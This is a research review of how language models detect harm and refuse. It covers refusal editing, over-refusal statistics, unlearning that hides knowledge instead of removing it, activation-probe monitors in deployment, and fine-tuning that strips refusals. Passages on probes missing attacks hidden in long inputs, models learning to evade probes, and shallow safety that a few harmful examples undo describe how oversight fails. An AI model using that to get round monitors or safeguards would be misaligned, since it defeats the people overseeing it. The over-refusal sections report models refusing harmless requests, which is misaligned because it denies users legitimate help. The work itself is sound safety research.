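Tracing where a fact normally enters the residual stream does not establish where an edit can change it. If the fact enters at layer 6, a sufficiently strong change at layer 10 can still override it before the output. Tracing had helped to reveal the role of feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject, and editing worked better on average when it targeted that token, but tracing did not help in choosing which layer to edit.

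Kasliwal and colleagues ran a control that bears on the same issue for refusal. They repeated their edit on the parts with the lowest scores, leaving everything else the same:

| Harmful requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | Llama, lowest-scoring parts | Llama, highest-scoring parts | Gemma-3-4B, unedited | Gemma, lowest-scoring parts | Gemma, highest-scoring parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
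| Crime | 42.2% | 65.0% | 83.6% | 34.8% | 79.8% | 90.8% |
| Hate | 61.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 64.6% | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Health | 12.2% | 19.0% | 51.4% | 4.6% | 62.6% | 52.2% |
| Legal | 4.4% | 18.8% | 42.6% | 1.0% | 27.2% | 36.8% |
| Sexual | 8.4% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 8.0% | 70.6% | 74.2% |

Choosing the highest-scoring parts gave an average advantage of about 20 points in Llama but less than 4 in Gemma, so training could produce refusals in Gemma almost as well in parts the search had ranked as unimportant. The choice still affected side effects on health requests. Editing the lowest-scoring parts made Gemma refuse 26.4 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 9.6 per cent for the highest-scoring parts.

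The Llama result is less decisive than it looks because both edits used the same strength. Editing the lowest-scoring parts caused almost no refusals of harmless requests, so a stronger edit there might have narrowed the gap.

The highest-scoring parts in Llama were also oddly located, mostly in layers 1 to 6 and the last layer. Few were in the middle layers, where other studies suggest that refusal becomes hard to change. The scoring method may explain this, because it compared a harmful prompt followed by the start of a refusal with the same prompt followed by the start of a compliant answer. The early layers receive different words in the two cases and the last layer must predict different continuations, so the method may have found parts that process refusal text instead of parts that determine whether the model refuses.

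### Reducing over-refusal

In Zhao's experiment, the hidden states at the end of harmless requests that a model refused still grouped with those of other harmless requests. If that is typical, over-refusal is mainly a routing failure, and editing the routing should reduce it without reducing correct refusals. In practice, fixes for over-refusal often reduce correct refusals too.

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied models that were briefly retrained after some of their layers were removed. The original Qwen model refused 97 per cent of unsafe prompts and 51 per cent of harmless ones. One retraining method, which used no safety examples, produced a model that refused 50 per cent of unsafe prompts and 6 per cent of harmless ones. The gap between the two rates hardly changed, falling from 46 to 44 points. The model refused both kinds of prompt less often but, by this measure, was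 no better at telling them apart.

A similar trade-off appears when developers give harmful examples less weight in safety training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that halving their weight made models answer more harmless requests, but lowered scores from 0.96 to 0.86 on one safety benchmark and from 0.98 to 0.88 on another. A more targeted method that uses a low-dimensional subspace associated with refusal reduced over-refusal by a comparable amount and kept the scores at 0.95 and 0.98. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, at least on these benchmarks.

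*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) offers one reason why the trade-off between safety and helpfulness is common. The neurons most important for safety overlapped heavily with those most important for helpfulness. Setting the shared neurons to the values that favour one made the other worse, so an edit that turns these neurons up or down as a group can't improve both.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) linked over-refusal to cues that models learn from harmful training examples. Models were more likely to refuse harmless requests that were close in meaning to those cues. Adding harmless training examples that resemble the cues reduced over-refusal more than using general harmless text. This changes which inputs lead to refusal, so it may be closer to correcting the boundary of a concept than to weakening its link to refusal. The study counted refusals by keyword, which can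 miss evasive replies that don't use the usual words.

Edits that increase refusal also make a model refuse more harmless prompts, and how many more depends on the method. *Steer2Edit* (2026) changed the weights of selected components in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which raised its average safety score from 49.9 to 88.1 per cent. Refusals on a set of about 1,000 harmless but borderline prompts also rose, from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent. Steering that caused about as many of these false refusals reached a safety score of only 60.5 per cent. The edited model presumably still refuses most of the borderline prompts that the original refused.

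### Hidden knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. If it works, the model should lack that knowledge no matter what question someone asks. If unlearning only changes routing, the model will perform badly on the usual test but still have the knowledge.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They used a multiple-choice benchmark to examine public models that had gone through unlearning on cybersecurity. Some of these models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to pick one of four letters, which is no better than guessing.

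凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known before unlearning, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the answer letters. A near-random score on the usual test is therefore poor evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge. The models may not have kept all of their original ability, though, because ranking an answer first is easier than producing it unaided.

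The report describes two ways unlearning hid the answers. In some models, cybersecurity text triggered a disturbance that disrupted the rest of the computation. This resembles a new routing rule, because the disturbance starts only if the model detects the topic. In others, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be outranked close to the output. For two unlearning methods, reversing a small part of the change raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, by Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), also reports a gap between apparent forgetting and resistance to recovery.

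Actually removing a fact is difficult because it may depend on many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of 18 facts, according to 凤凰网. After the researchers disrupted the neurons that linked *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model instead named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. Qwen's replacement of Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor may be a cruder example of a model losing part of what it needs to recall a fact and giving an answer that fits the remaining clues.

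The same neurons can also serve harmless knowledge. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting it to remove knowledge of hacking could weaken an answer about the Bible.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by directing dangerous knowledge into separate modules during pretraining, so that whoever runs the model can switch those modules off. They have not tested the method on models as large as the leading ones. Anthropic also cautions that some capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

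## Can a monitor rely on what the model detects?

When a model answers a phishing request that its activations mark as harmful, software could read that signal and block the reply, pass the conversation to a slower but more accurate checker, or steer the model towards refusing. Text is also becoming a poorer guide to how models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this makes monitoring activations more urgent.

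### Detectors that need little or no training

Latent Guard, the monitor from *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, is the most direct use of what the model detects. It takes the activation at the last token of the request and checks whether it is closer to the activations for harmful requests or harmless ones. It can therefore classify the request before the model writes anything.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Latent Guard correctly classified 75 per cent of the persuasive prompts that Qwen2 had complied with, while Llama Guard 3 correctly classified only 17.8 per cent. A backup monitor would be useful for prompts like these, which the model fails to refuse.

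All the prompts in that test are harmful, though, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Latent Guard evidently does not flag everything, since it also did well on harmless requests that models wrongly refused. But neither test measures how often it would raise false alarms on ordinary traffic.

Zhao and colleagues claim that, overall, Latent Guard is competitive with Llama Guard 3 and beats it in some cases. They single out persuasion and over-refusal as its strengths, so there is less reason to prefer it for other kinds of manipulation. It should also fail wherever the harm signal is missing. Latent Guard reads that signal at the end of a request, where *HARC* found almost none for requests presented as code, so it would probably miss many of those requests.

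Yin and colleagues built a detector that draws on more of the network by combining the outputs of many components that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. It can therefore use the signals that persist when a model answers a manipulated request. They call it training-free because it doesn't fit a classifier, but it still needs examples of harmful and harmless prompts to compute the refusal direction and choose the components. They describe its performance across safety benchmarks as competitive in aggregate, so it may still perform poorly on some of them.

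Shone and Dunlap tested detectors that need no labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks, based on the passages that activated each neuron most and its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They might be most useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected enough examples to train a probe.

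### Probes in deployed systems

The monitors that companies have built for real traffic use trained probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work behind the probes that now screen requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. These probes read a middle layer of the model at every token of the prompt, but not of the reply.

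Anthropic's system is mainly meant to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks the request together with the reply as the model writes it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). A probe for cyber misuse at Reflection AI, another developer, also covers both sides of the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tried three layers of the company's Beam model and chose layer 26.

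At each token, the simplest of these probes uses the logistic function to turn its score, w·h + b, into a probability. The monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds a threshold τ. Scores for single tokens can be erratic, so Cunningham and colleagues average them over a sliding window before applying the logistic function. Alfano and colleagues instead give the probe a small memory that it updates at each token, so its score can depend on earlier tokens.

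The choice of threshold depends on which errors matter most. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold τ that minimises a weighted average of error rates on a separate set of prompts. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Alfano and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1 or 5 per cent of harmless conversations trigger any alarm.

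### What a probe costs

A probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed, whereas a separate language model has to process the whole conversation again. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini as the classifier.

The paper's chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent on test prompts, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71 per cent for the smaller Flash Lite. A related probe had an error of 2.50 per cent in the main results, also worse than Flash, although one passage in the paper says it outperformed all the language models.

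Combining a probe with a language model works well. In a cascade, the probe classifies the clear cases and the language model classifies the uncertain ones. One cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the difference in error could be due to chance.

Cunningham and colleagues also use a cascade. A linear probe screens all the traffic and sends whatever it flags to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 per cent for Anthropic's previous system. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier that reads whole exchanges, and about one-eighth as much as a cascade without probes.

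Even a probe that needs little computation can slow a model down, because the software has to wait for the probe's score before releasing each token. With 64 people using Beam at once on four GPUs (the chips that run the model), putting the probe on one of those chips reduced output by 4.8 per cent. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Alfano and colleagues emphasise a smaller loss of 0.6 per cent, but they achieved it by running the probe on a separate fifth GPU.

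### False alarms when harm is rare

Harmful requests make up a small share of ordinary traffic, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If a share π of requests is harmful, the monitor catches a share r of those, and it flags a share f of harmless requests, then the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose missed 8.58 per cent of short attack prompts and flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a million requests include 100 harmful ones, and the probe catches about 91 of them. It also flags about 7,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 1.3 per cent of its alarms, or about one in 78, are correct.

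If one request in 100 were harmful, 57 per cent of the same probe's alarms would be correct. So an error rate from a benchmark where half the prompts are harmful is a poor predictor of how useful an alarm will be in practice.

This is the main reason for using cascades. Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash checks each of those 7,091 alarms and makes errors independently of the probe. On the same kinds of prompt, it flags 0.3 per cent of harmless requests and misses 8.58 per cent of attacks. It would pass on about 21 false alarms and 84 correct ones, so 80 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the harmless requests that a probe wrongly flags are likely to be harder than average for a language model to classify too.

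Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05 per cent amounts to 500 flags per million exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, a million exchanges would include only 100 harmful ones, so at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms.

### Long inputs

Probes can fail badly on inputs unlike their training data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones in which a harmful request appeared before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

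| How the classifier combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Probe with a weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Probe using the highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
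| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Averaging the scores of all tokens fails because the harmless tokens far outnumber the harmful ones. If 100 harmful tokens score +10 each and 899,900 others score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the harmful tokens.

Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59 per cent chance of triggering at least one. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests is a compromise. It uses ten-token windows, which a harmful passage can dominate but a single odd token cannot.

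It did worse on conversations that became harmful over several turns, missing 26 per cent of them compared with 14 per cent for Flash. Its training data included such conversations, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these errors.

### Other changes in the input

In Alfano and colleagues' main test, their probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, compared with 72.7 per cent for Kimi K3, a large language model that read the text. Both used a threshold meant to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless conversations.

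The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 is smaller than it looks, partly because the probe also flagged more harmless passages (10.8 per cent against 7.2). When they only had to tell whether a conversation contained any harm, the two were nearly equal, catching 94.1 and 92.6 per cent of harmful conversations. The probe was also trained on about a million passages labelled in the same way as the test set, whereas Kimi K3 was given only written instructions.

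The probe's main advantage is finding where the harm occurs, which matters for stopping a model mid-task. But in 795 of 2,828 harmful conversations, it first raised an alarm after the first harmful passage, and in another 168 it never raised one.

The probe lost its advantage at low false-alarm rates on single requests about cybersecurity, which differ from the long conversations in its training data. At the stricter threshold, it caught 67.6 per cent of harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6 per cent and flagged one. When harmful requests are rare, Kimi K3's lower false-alarm rate probably matters more than the extra ten percentage points of harmful requests that the probe catches.

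The false-alarm rate also varied by source. The threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of harmless conversations flagged 2.5 per cent of those generated for the study, 6.9 per cent of those from deployment and roughly 19 per cent of those from one outside supplier. It flagged only 0.56 per cent of a separate collection of harmless coding sessions. Anyone using such a probe therefore has to check the threshold on their own traffic.

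The monitored model can also change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that companies routinely compress and fine-tune their models, and that earlier work had not systematically tested whether existing probes stay reliable afterwards. A monitor that reads text doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's internal representations.

People can also make a monitor less effective by adapting their requests to it, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques do not significantly reduce this risk.

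### Harm, topic and depth

A probe may flag harmless text because of its topic, much as Wang and colleagues' probes flagged safe requests that contained alarming words. Kramár and colleagues included harmless cybersecurity questions in the training data to prevent this. Their chosen probe still flagged 6.7 per cent of new questions of this kind, about ten times the rate for ordinary prompts.

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1 per cent of the same questions, so confusing topic with harm isn't unique to probes. The line between attacking and defending a computer system is often unclear even to someone who understands the request.

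A monitor that reads a single early layer can also miss content that becomes readable only in later layers, such as Frank's questions about Tibet and perhaps his requests in cipher. Reading a middle layer reduces this risk, and Cunningham and colleagues describe a probe that uses activations from several layers.

A monitor could succeed even if the model itself does not detect harm. Alfano and colleagues' probe has about 350,000 adjustable weights, a nonlinear step and its own memory, so it could identify a harmful conversation by combining many features of the text that the model never combines in that way.

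### Training against a probe

A company with a good probe might want to use it to train the model as well as to monitor it. But the model may then learn to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless, without changing its behavior.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a small model that had not yet received safety training. The researchers trained probes to recognise when the model was writing a toxic reply to an online comment, then used the probes in two kinds of training.

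One kind added the probe's score to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + λ·p(h)

Here L_text measures how badly the model predicts the training text, p(h) is the probability of toxicity according to the probe, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The training process keeps the probe fixed and changes the model. The slope of the penalty with respect to the activation is

λ·p(1 − p)·w

where w is the probe's weight vector. Training therefore pushes activations directly against w. The model can lower the penalty by becoming less toxic, but also by representing toxicity along some other direction.

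The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training on the same text. New probes trained on the changed model scored 0.957 to 0.973, so toxicity was still detectable. The penalty also did little to limit toxic replies. Ordinary training on toxic comments raised their share from 22 to 38 per cent, while training with the penalty raised it to 35 per cent.

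The other kind was preference training. The model wrote five replies to each comment, and training made the reply with the lowest toxicity score more likely and the one with the highest score less likely. For comparison, Wehner and Fritz repeated this with a classifier that judged only the text. Before training, 23 per cent of replies were toxic.

| What scored the replies | Toxic replies afterwards | AUC of probes used in training | AUC of other existing probes | AUC of probes trained afterwards |
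|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes used in training remained accurate, probably because they were used only to choose between finished replies, so training never directly optimized the activations against the probes' weights. But the text classifier was used in the same way, and probes did worst after training with it. Wehner and Fritz suggest that using a probe to choose the preferred reply encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads.

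The differences could also be noise. Each experiment was run once, and toxicity was measured on only 100 prompts, so the gap between 14 and 15 per cent is a single reply. If the result with the text classifier is real, training can make a monitor less accurate even when it never involves a probe.

Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining the probes afterwards is usually enough. This works for toxicity because anyone can label a toxic reply by reading it. It would be much harder for deception, where the text may not show whether the model is lying, and training on a probe is most attractive in such cases. Wehner and Fritz also cite a study by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade ordinary linear probes during reinforcement learning, although probes that used attention or the highest token score were harder to evade.

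### When refusals are the only measure

Many evaluations count refusals without examining the model's internals. Frank's study of Chinese models shows how misleading this can be. He asked each model 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and an automated judge scored the answers that weren't refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (propaganda).

| Model | Refusals out of 16 | Average slant of the other answers |
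|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B (April 2025) | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (February 2026) | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) | 0 | 5.00 |
| GLM-4-9B | 3 | 1.08 |

Frank describes refusals as falling from 25 per cent to zero across three generations of Qwen while slanted answers rose to the maximum. But the oldest of the three refused only once, so refusals rose before they fell.

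Refusals fell from four to none, which is too few to establish a trend. Frank's survey of other models shows how unstable such small samples are. With eight questions, Kimi-K2 seemed to censor Chinese political topics 88 percentage points more often than comparable Western ones, but with 32 questions the gap was nine points. The rise in slant is also uncertain, because it depends on one automated judge and all the Qwen models were already close to the maximum.

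When GLM-4-9B answers, it is nearly neutral, while the Qwen3.5 models repeat the government's position. Yet GLM-4-9B looks more censored if we count only refusals, because the Qwen3.5 models answer everything. Training can teach a model to respond to a sensitive topic in ways other than refusing. If a developer replaces refusals with propaganda, the refusal count will fall and the model will wrongly appear less censored.

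Reading the activations would not reveal the slant either, because probes can recognise sensitive questions in GLM-4-9B as well as in the Qwen models. Someone has to examine the answers. Frank paired each question with one of the same form about a Western event, matching the Tiananmen massacre, for example, with the 1970 killing of student protesters at Kent State University. Every model answered the Western questions almost neutrally, so the slant showed up in the difference between the paired answers, even in models that refused neither question.

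## Why is trained refusal fragile, and can training fix it?

Further training on a hundred harmful examples can remove nearly all of a chat model's refusals. Early detection and late decision may explain why. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learns to recognise harm during pretraining, and that safety training only links this recognition to refusal. If that link is a small addition to an otherwise unchanged model, a little more training could break it. The model would still recognise harm, but this recognition would no longer prevent it from producing harmful text.

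This argument depends on pretraining supplying the detection, on safety training changing little else, and on refusal breaking at the link.

### Detection before and after harmful training

Probes can detect harm early in base models, though style and vocabulary explain some of that result. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) probed three base models and the chat models made from them. The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 in the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.834 to 0.846. So most of the signal the probes detected was present before safety training, and much of it was vocabulary.

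After six chat models were each fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, they refused at most 6 per cent of harmful requests. Probes fitted to the original models still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the fine-tuned models, with an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995. This agrees with the earlier finding that detection survives fine-tuning.

The probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, but its scores had shifted. In 49 of 72 tests, its original threshold classified at most 60 per cent of prompts correctly, because harmful and harmless prompts had moved to the same side of it. Later layers might have a similar problem. A harmful request could still produce a stronger signal than a harmless one, but the signal might no longer be strong enough to trigger a refusal.

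### What preference training changes

An earlier study by a different group, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how training makes a model less toxic. They gave GPT-2 medium about 24,600 pairs of continuations, one harmless (y⁺) and one toxic (y⁻), and used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

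where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the harmless continuation becomes more likely than it was originally and the toxic one less likely.

To see what had changed inside, they wrote each feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = φ(kᵢ·x)

The vector kᵢ determines when neuron i is active, and the neuron then adds the vector vᵢ to the residual stream. φ is the block's nonlinear function. In some neurons, vᵢ promotes swear words and insults.

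Training cut the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic neurons were almost unchanged, and the weights in every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. Many small changes in earlier layers had moved x away from the vectors kᵢ that activate the toxic neurons. When the researchers made seven of these neurons easier to activate, the score rose to 0.458.

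The result is good evidence that training did not remove the model's ability to write toxic text. It is weaker evidence for Zhou's account, because promoting swear words, as this neuron does, is different from detecting harm, and GPT-2 medium learned to continue the text differently rather than to refuse.

Lee later co-authored a study that revised this explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) gave the toxic neurons in four models the activity they had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. Slightly more than half moved the model away from toxicity, while the others moved it towards toxicity.

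Setting all the neurons that helped to their post-DPO values matched or beat DPO in two models and came close in the other two. This is unsurprising because the test left out the neurons that pushed the other way. But it does show that a "thin" change can involve many components, since DPO slightly changed nearly all of them.

### The first words of a reply

Safety training can also be thin in time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models on the text of harmful answers. At each position k, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

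D(π_chat(· | x, y₍<k₎) ‖ π_base(· | x, y₍<k₎))

where x is the request and y₍<k₎ is the answer so far. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its next words much as the base model did.

A second test shows why safety training that changes only the first words of a reply can look sufficient. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of harmful requests, but only 2.1 per cent when its reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Base models were trained on text containing many refusals and can already complete one, so safety training only has to make them produce the opening words.

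Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse partway through a reply. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own replies, so if these always open with a refusal, training never penalises what would have followed a different opening.

Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0 per cent when it contained the first 40.

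This finding is about token positions in the reply, not layers. It fits a model that decides at the end of the prompt whether to refuse. It also explains why a harm signal that returns during the reply may have little effect, since training never taught the model to act on it there.

Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples by training the chat model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half of the time, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. They also trained the model on its own replies to harmless instructions, to keep it useful. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued harmfully in 2.8 per cent of cases, and when given 40 tokens, in 4.5 per cent. Its win rate against an older model on general instructions fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Further training on harmful data could still undo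 the improvement, although in several cases it did less damage than it had to the original model.

A second remedy applies when a company lets customers fine-tune its model. It multiplies the usual learning signal for token t by

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ[log π₀(yₜ) − log π(yₜ)])

where π₀ is now the original chat model. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the training token becomes more likely than it was originally. Suppose training has already made a token 7.4 times as likely, a difference of 2 in log-probability. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.04. With β = 0.1, the value for later tokens, it is still 0.90. The model can therefore learn a new task but can hardly change how its replies begin.

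After training on 100 harmful examples with this constraint, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 4.6 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent without it. The constraint usually reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly, but it lowered accuracy on primary-school maths from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent.

Later work supports the idea that refusal can extend further into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the template tokens that open the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through replies. Probes at these tokens separated harmful from harmless text increasingly well as the reply grew longer, and much better than probes at the reply's own words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages. On average across three models, this suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful reply 2.7 times as strongly as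 standard DPO did.

### Safety layers in the lower half

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, found that protecting earlier layers matters more than we would expect if refusal depended on a thin link in the later layers. They identified a short run of consecutive layers that is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Counting from 0, these "safety layers" were 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini, all of which have 32 layers. In the smaller gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers, they were 6 to 11.

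Freezing these layers while the rest of the model learned from new data largely preserved refusal. In the Llama models, the frozen layers end before the halfway point, and so before the depth where refusal seems to become hard to change. Fine-tuning evidently damaged something earlier than a late decision, probably the detection of harm or the form in which it reaches later layers. Pretraining may therefore not supply all the detection that refusal relies on, even though Zhou and colleagues' classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in base models as in chat models.

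*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* examined where the damage occurs. The researchers ran the original and damaged models on the same text and, at every step, replaced the damaged model's residual stream at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned abruptly when the replacement was made around layers 15 to 17. In the other five models, the change came between halfway and about four-fifths of the way up. The layers above that point could still produce a refusal from the original activations, even though the harmful training had changed those layers too.

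Freezing everything up to that depth did little to preserve refusal. When the researchers did this and repeated the training with 100 harmful examples, none of the six models refused more than 4 per cent of harmful requests. In Llama, the point at which the original activations restored refusal moved up to layers 27 and 28. Freezing the safety layers that Li's group had published did little better. The four models tested this way refused at most 19 per cent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well.

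These results don't contradict the original experiment, which used ordinary instructions and data containing a hidden trigger, not plainly harmful examples. Freezing does help when there are few harmful examples. Llama still refused normally after ten of them but not after 25. When 5 per cent of a mixed set of 100 examples was harmful, the protected model kept refusing 74 to 92 per cent of harmful requests and still learned its task. When 15 per cent was harmful, it refused only 8 to 14 per cent of those requests. Freezing could therefore protect against a customer accidentally including harmful examples, but not against someone who chooses the data. Frozen weights also limit what the model can learn, as *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes. That paper instead uses the model's layer activations to filter the training data.

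In most models, changing only a few layers at one end of the network was also enough to remove most refusals. This fits a process with several necessary stages better than one with a single weak point. Detection, routing and writing must all work to produce a refusal, so damage to any of them can prevent it.

Freezing also raised the share of replies to harmful requests that contained neither a recognisable refusal nor unsafe content, from 7 to 30 per cent, which refusal counts don't capture. About two-thirds of these replies contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The protected layers may still have been signalling harm after the model had lost its usual way of refusing.

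### Separate directions, shared weights

If safety training changed a distinct set of directions in weight space, a company could protect that set and train only the rest. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from the chat model's and ranked the directions of change by size. They also trained versions specifically for safety.

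They then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful replies. Keeping only the part of the new update that lay along the largest safety-training directions increased the update's effect more than keeping a random part of the same size, for maths as well as harm. When 20 per cent of the new data was harmful, removing those directions from the update reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

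In a third experiment, they measured how much the main directions of two updates overlap:

overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(q, r)

The columns of Q and R are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two sets of directions, q and r are the numbers of columns, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Two walls that meet at a right angle have an overlap of 0.5, because their planes share one of their two directions. The largest overlap was between maths training and harmful training or, in the models trained specifically for safety, between maths training and safety training. If safety had its own region, safety training and harmful training should overlap most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

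Ponkshe and colleagues compared activations for maths prompts with those for two collections of harmful prompts. The harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths. The researchers conclude that safety is not linearly separable from other behaviour, even in activations.

This conclusion is too strong for activations. Ponkshe's group compared the directions along which activations vary most, and a direction can separate two groups perfectly without being one of those. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 for both harmful and harmless prompts and reflects the topic. The second is always 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. Both groups vary almost entirely along the first number, so their main directions overlap completely, even though the second number is enough to tell them apart. Harmfulness and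 refusal could therefore have separate directions in the activations that the group compared.

The weight results are more convincing, and they are compatible with separate activation directions because one weight can affect several perpendicular directions at once. For example, a harm direction of (0.6, 0.8) is perpendicular to a maths direction of (0.8, −0.6). If training changes a weight so that the first number in a layer's output rises by 1, the projection on the harm direction rises by 0.6 and the projection on the maths direction rises by 0.8. The training signal for either concept will therefore alter the same weight, even though the concepts are separate in the output.

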